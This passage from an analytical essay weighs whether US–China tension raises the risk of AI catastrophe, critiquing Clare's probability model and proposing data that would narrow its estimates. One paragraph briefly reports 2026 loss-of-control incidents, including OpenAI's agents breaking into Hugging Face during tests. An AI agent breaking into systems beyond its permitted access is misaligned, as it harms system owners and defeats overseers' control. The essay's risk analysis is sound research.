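Clare's academic critics also said that his model lacked feedback. Project Ploughshares' *US China Considerations Report* (2025) treats great power competition as both a cause and a consequence of new military technology, while Clare's model has causation running in only one direction. Suppose a 10% fall in tension leads states to spend 5% less on new weapons, and a 10% fall in spending lowers tension by 4%. A summit that first cut tension by 10% would then cut spending by 5%, which would lower tension by another 2%, and so on, for a total fall of 12.5%. A one-way model would miss a fifth of that fall. Feedback can also have the opposite effect, because some technologies, such as spy satellites, have calmed rivals.

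The guessed inputs are a bigger problem. The example above gives a total risk of 0.03% with the lowest number in each of Clare's ranges, and 5.4% with the highest. Most of that spread comes from the chance that deploying a new weapon causes a catastrophe. Varying that input alone moves the total from about 0.06% to 3.5%. Varying the chance of war from 10% to 50%, which Clare considers a reasonable range for the coming decades, moves it only from 0.28% to 0.69%.

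Clare accepted that some of his probabilities could change tenfold with more research, but argued that the risk differs so much from path to path that his main conclusion, the importance of new weapons, would survive most such changes. This is a sensible defence of his ranking of the paths, but it does not settle whether the total risk is nearer to 0.1% or 2%.

### Whether companies would race anyway

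AI developers might take the same risks even if relations between nuclear powers were calm. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and the leading American companies compete with one another at least as directly as with Chinese ones. In models of races between firms, disaster can occur even without enmity. Kempkey and colleagues are unsure whether smaller wars would do more than ordinary competition over AI to make people deploy it hastily. They mention two loss-of-control incidents from the summer of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and one at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both happened during tests, without a military crisis to prompt them.

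If commercial pressure is enough by itself to keep the risk high, Ord's button would achieve less than he expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from AI is 10% now. It would fall to 9% if the great powers became friends while companies still competed, or if companies cooperated while governments stayed hostile, and to 3% if both rivalries ended. A researcher who studied each rivalry separately would find that ending it removed only one percentage point, and would conclude that neither mattered much, although ending both would remove seven.

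Even in a race that companies began, tension could add to the danger by weakening regulation, without changing any company's plans. Governments can require tests or delay a release for every company at once, but fear of a rival country gives them a reason not to. American policy since 2022 cannot settle whether tension has this effect, because the United States and China never came close to war in that time.

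### Data that would narrow the range

Better forecasts of war would help less than one might expect, because the chance of war is not the most important input. Nobody can measure how dangerous a weapon is before it is invented, but researchers could measure how much war makes states rush weapons into use. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima after a single nuclear test, held three weeks earlier. A list of major weapons showing how long each was tested before it was first fielded and whether that was in war or peace would give some basis for the gap between 15% and 50% in the example.

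Researchers would also need a measure of tension. 80,000 Hours imagines a "tension metre" that works like a thermometer, but nobody has built one. Clare considered counting vetoes in the UN Security Council or comparing military spending with the size of the world economy, but used his own estimate of the chance of war instead. A better measure could combine such indicators with regular forecasts. Researchers could then compare it with what AI developers do, such as how many weeks they test a model before releasing it and what share of their staff work on safety. Companies publish few of these figures, though they have most of them.

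A sudden crisis unrelated to AI, such as a collision between warships, would allow the most informative comparison. If AI developers that work closely with their armed forces then shortened their testing and other developers did not, competition for customers would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. One crisis would prove little, and researchers would have to start collecting data before it happened.

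Some of the uncertainties that Kempkey and colleagues list can be studied now. Engineers can test how much a safety measure slows a model or reduces its ability. Researchers could interview officers in current wars to learn whether they reject unpredictable AI systems or accept them to gain an advantage. They could also survey officials to learn how many believe that whoever gets powerful AI first will win permanently, which is the belief most likely to make countries rush when tensions are high.

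Forecasters could also estimate the effect directly, as they did for nuclear catastrophe in the survey by Williams and colleagues. A survey about AI would need to ask them how likely an AI catastrophe is if China and the United States fight, and how much of any difference from the risk without a war would be caused by the fighting itself. It could also include a question about a decade of hostility without fighting, which Clare left out. The answers would still be judgements, but they would show whether informed people even agree on whether tension raises or lowers the risk.
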